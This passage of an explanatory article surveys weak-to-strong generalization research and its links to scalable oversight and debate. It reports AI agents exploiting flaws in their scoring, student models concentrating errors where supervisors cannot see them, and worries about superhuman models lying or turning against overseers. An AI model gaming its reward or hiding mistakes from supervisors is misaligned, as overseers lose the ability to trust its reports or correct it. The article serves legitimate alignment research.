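Some of their best methods relied heavily on what the student had already learned. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's activations, without using labels, for a signal that might separate good replies from bad ones. It then gave more weight to training examples where this signal matched the weak label. Finally, it adjusted the student to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places. This method makes sense if the original explanation is right, so its success is some evidence for that explanation.

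The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues attributed the failure on code to the method's reliance on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker there than on maths.

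The method they tried at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic called it the agents' most effective method, but according to the full study it had scored 0.78 on the original task, so the top-scoring method seems not to have been tested at that scale.

The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects the label using the strong model's initial preference. On the production data, those preferences were too slight to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspected they had measured the preferences badly, because they had only asked the model to answer A or B in a single word, without reasoning first.

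## What does the result say about supervising AI smarter than humans?

The experiments show that a small model's flawed labels can bring out knowledge a larger model already has. Whether people could do the same with a superhuman model depends on how closely their position would resemble the small model's. The International Conference on Machine Learning chose the paper by Burns and colleagues for an oral presentation in 2024, which most accepted papers don't get. Later objections, including some of the sharpest from the team itself, have mostly been about what the measurements imply rather than the measurements themselves.

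### Aschenbrenner's argument

In a December 2023 post on X introducing the work of Burns and colleagues, Aschenbrenner wrote that superhuman AI systems should intuitively "know" if they're acting safely, and asked whether people could "summon" such concepts with only weak supervision. In the superalignment chapter of Situational Awareness, he gave the example of a model that breaks the law. The model would probably understand that it was doing so, so people would only have to draw out a concept it already had. He was also encouraged that RLHF on English conversations tends to improve a model's behaviour in French. He expected fairly simple methods to steer generalization in the right direction, but admitted he might be biased because he had helped introduce the approach.

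In June 2024 Aschenbrenner told Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that pretraining was "alignment-neutral" because it gives a model an understanding of bad behaviour but no plan to carry it out. He expected misbehaviour to come from training by trial and error on long tasks. An AI rewarded for making money may find that fraud works, and training then reinforces the fraud. RLHF can penalise only the fraud that people notice, and Aschenbrenner considered finding a successor to it a hard but solvable technical problem. He also thought the first automated researchers might reason in plain English, which people could read, but he expected more efficient designs to remove that advantage.

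His argument does not establish how a system will act, since a system can recognise fraud and still commit it. Weak-to-strong training could at best produce a reliable detector, which developers would still have to use to control the system that acts. Burns and colleagues hoped to draw out judgements about safety, honesty, instruction-following and code security. Ideally, these judgements would be robust enough to serve as a reward model. Failing that, people could question the detector by hand and use its answers to look for a better solution.

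### Where the analogy is weakest

A superhuman model trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think. If developers then train it on human labels, it may learn to give the answer a person would give, mistakes included, even when it could give a better one. The student models in the experiments had no comparable preparation for imitating small models, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. The results may therefore be encouraging partly because small models are hard to imitate.

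The team tested an extreme version of this by making imitation trivial. It added a line to every question that gave the small model's verdict ("correct" or "incorrect") and asked what the student thought, so the student could match its training labels just by repeating the verdict. With naive finetuning, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although several tasks still showed a real gain.

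This is a worst case, since nobody will print a human's verdict beside every question. But the student had the same pretrained knowledge as before, and it lost nearly all the benefit of that knowledge when it had an easy way to match the labels. A superhuman model that could predict human verdicts almost perfectly might have a similar problem.

The other weakness is what the team called pretraining leakage. Many of the tasks resembled things people had already written about. Simple science questions, for example, almost certainly appeared in GPT-4's pretraining data in some form. A superhuman model may instead acquire its most important knowledge through reinforcement learning, without human examples, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out. The image experiment partly answers this objection, because its students had never seen category labels. But people can recognise those categories,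 so the experiment did not test superhuman knowledge.

Both problems would make the published results too optimistic. Human supervisors may also make different kinds of mistakes than small language models do, and the kind of mistake strongly affects what the student model learns. Burns and colleagues suggested testing directly whether the pattern holds by having third-graders supervise the strongest current models.

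### What the plan takes for granted

In an appendix, the team listed six further assumptions behind its plan for an automated alignment researcher. The team did not take these assumptions for granted, and wanted researchers to test them or prepare for them to be wrong.

One assumption was that a pretrained base model would be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so no reason to deceive its trainers. Aschenbrenner's description of pretraining fits this, but the assumption does not cover what later training adds. The closest thing so far to the automated researcher in the plan is the group of Claude agents that Anthropic set to work on weak-to-strong training in 2026. These were fully trained assistants, not base models, and they exploited flaws in their scoring. Their behavior means that people can't take an automated researcher's reported progress at face value, even on a task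 with a numerical score, though it is far from evidence of a hidden long-term goal.

The team also assumed that a concept such as honesty would be natural to future models and would extend to superhuman cases as people would want. Some recent evidence on self-knowledge is encouraging. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. They used the model's own answers as training labels where it predicted that it could, and adjusted labels from GPT-2 elsewhere. This raised PGR from 46% to 65% on science questions and from 4% to 15% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. The predictor also worked on kinds of questions it had not seen in training.

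Lang and colleagues also found that trusting a student's confidence without such a check can leave it less accurate than its supervisor. On BoolQ, a student trained with OpenAI's confidence loss was 62.2% accurate, compared with 64.9% for its supervisor. Lang and colleagues needed correct answers from other datasets to train the predictor, and nobody has such answers for questions beyond human ability. The evidence that models have natural concepts therefore comes from cases where people can already check them.

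The plan also needs time. The team assumed a gradual takeoff, in which somewhat superhuman models would exist for long enough to help solve the rest of the problem. Six months later, Aschenbrenner was less comfortable with that assumption. He told Patel that in under a year or two, AI could go from systems whose failures would be bad to systems whose failures would be catastrophic, and he called the transition an "incredibly hairy period for alignment". Anthropic's 2026 study shows that models can do useful alignment research before they are superintelligent, as the plan requires, but it doesn't show how long that stage will last.

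The team also assumed that the first useful automated researchers would be only moderately superhuman, perhaps at most four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) ahead of their supervisors in effective compute. This measure counts better algorithms as extra computing power. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post about the paper, Leike put superintelligence more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level and left the automated researchers to handle the rest of that gap.

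Leike thought naive weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude. Judging work is usually easier than producing it, which could cover another one or two, leaving one or two for AI-assisted oversight or other methods. The estimate for judging had some basis in OpenAI's earlier experiments, where workers could judge answers from models two to three orders of magnitude beyond the level at which they could write answers themselves. Leike called the overall target a rough guess with sizeable error bars.

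He also pointed out that models have uneven skills. GPT-4 could beat anyone at trivia but was worse at arithmetic than most educated people. By the time a model matches alignment researchers at everything they do, it may be far better than them at many other things, so the gap between them could be larger than the target.

In the weak-to-strong experiments, PGR rose with student size on the language tasks but fell on chess, so it's unclear how much a wider gap between supervisor and student hurts. The evidence from oversight experiments is clearer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. In all four, the overseer succeeded less often as the system it was checking grew stronger.

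The team also assumed that it could postpone hard philosophical questions about human values and still avoid the worst outcomes. Weak-to-strong experiments can't test this, because the researchers choose the right answers in advance.

### Mistakes the supervisor can't see

The sixth assumption was that the concepts drawn out of a model would stay accurate under optimization, or that little optimization would be needed. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail on the unusual ones that training can produce. Leike acknowledged that the team had not yet studied how robust its reward models were. If a student model's errors are mainly ones its supervisor can't detect, more checking by the same supervisor won't reveal the problem.

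*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) looked for errors of this kind by giving students conflicting goals. A small, weak model labelled which of two replies was more harmless. The researchers trained one student on those labels alone, and another on the labels plus a conflicting goal, which was either a direct reward for harmful predictions or extra training on helpfulness. They then collected the test questions that the first student got right and the second got wrong. Their "deception score" is the share of these questions that the strong model knew and the weak model didn't. A model "knew" an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer at least 75% confidence.

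If the conflicting goal causes 100 new mistakes and 30 of them fall on such questions, the score is 0.3. In the reward modelling tests, scores ranged from around 0.2 to above 0.5 and rose as the gap between the models widened. Part of the rise occurs because a stronger student knows more that its supervisor doesn't, but in the case the researchers checked, the scores grew faster than this extra knowledge did. Training through an intermediate model reduced the scores somewhat. Keeping only the labels on which the supervisor was both correct and confident did not help.

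Yang and colleagues suspected that strong models can detect what their supervisors don't know and exploit it. A simpler explanation is that weak labels guide the student most firmly on questions the supervisor understands, so a competing goal has the most influence on the questions it doesn't. Removing the uncertain labels would not fix this, because the student would then have no guidance on those questions. Under both explanations, the errors are concentrated where the supervisor is least likely to notice them, but a student that deliberately looked for the supervisor's blind spots would be much harder to correct.

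In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (April 2026), Osooli, Batool and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter one on two sets of human judgements about safe replies. They trained each model either by finetuning or by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Their "blind-spot deception" score is the share of the strong model's errors where it had less than 25% confidence in the right answer while the weak model was unsure (25% to 75% confidence). The score measures confident mistakes, not intent to deceive.

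| Weak model's training | Strong model's training | Score on PKU-SafeRLHF | Score on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | Finetuning | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Finetuning | Reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning | Finetuning | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.073 |

When the supervisor and dataset were the same, the student trained by reinforcement learning always had the higher score, as one would expect if optimization amplifies flaws in the weak labels. But the strong models got between 47% and 56% of the 5,000 test comparisons wrong, so they did little better than guessing, or worse. The study therefore can't show how a student would fail after generalizing well.

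Osooli and colleagues also found that the score was higher when the strong model's confidence varied more across repeated rounds of weak labelling. The rank correlation was 0.929 over the eight settings and 0.893 without the most extreme one. Developers could measure this variation without correct labels, so it could serve as a warning sign if the pattern holds. The researchers called the result exploratory because it covered only eight settings and one family of models, and they did not test whether reducing the variation reduces the errors.

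### Combining generalization with oversight

Leike had a more basic worry about using weak-to-strong generalization where nobody can check the answers. He called this a "leap of faith" and expected superhuman models to understand when people were taking it, which would make that a natural time for a model to turn against them.

He responded by suggesting that the approach be combined with scalable oversight. For example, people could compare answers with the help of AI critiques, and developers could use weak-to-strong methods to train a strong reward model on those comparisons. In another version, people would judge debates between AI systems, and a strong model would learn to extend their judgements to new debates. Developers could also train a model by other means and use a second model, trained with weak-to-strong methods, only to check it.

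Leike saw these methods as consistency checks. A model that lies would have to keep its story consistent under questioning, in debate and against copies of itself trained in other ways. Each added check raises the ability it needs to lie undetected. This is a good argument for using several methods at once, but the checks must keep improving as models do, so that lying undetected always takes more ability than the best models have.

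Researchers soon tried combinations of this kind. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had one auxiliary model defend an answer to a science question and another attack it, and the weak model read both arguments before labelling the answer. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) also used debate while training the weak model. A large model produced arguments on both sides, and the small model learned from correct labels with those arguments as context. The small model then labelled data for the strong student. Combining several weak models made long arguments more useful, and the full method improved results on OpenAI's language benchmarks. These are the same kind of tasks as in the original paper, so the doubts about imitation and pretraining leakage still apply.

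Elasky and colleagues examined when a critic helps a weaker judge, testing five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing only from the model that proposed the answer. The judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong answers, which is valuable in training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the mistake. In the other two pairs, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. If people behave similarly, an AI critic will help them only if it is better than they are at spotting errors and they still check what it tells them.

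In the same experiments, a single critique did about as well as a longer exchange. More rounds may matter when developers use the verdicts as rewards, which Elasky and colleagues did not test. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) covers that case. The researchers weakened a judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts stayed more accurate during training when a critic answered the proposer, and more accurate still when the proposer could reply. In preliminary tests with a normal judge, the proposer's reply brought no advantage.

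People might also supervise by suggesting revisions instead of giving verdicts. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model only suggested how a stronger one should revise its answer, which is easier than solving the problem or judging the result. Good suggestions improved the stronger model on reasoning and alignment tests. However, the method still depends on having some way to identify and filter out the weak model's bad suggestions.
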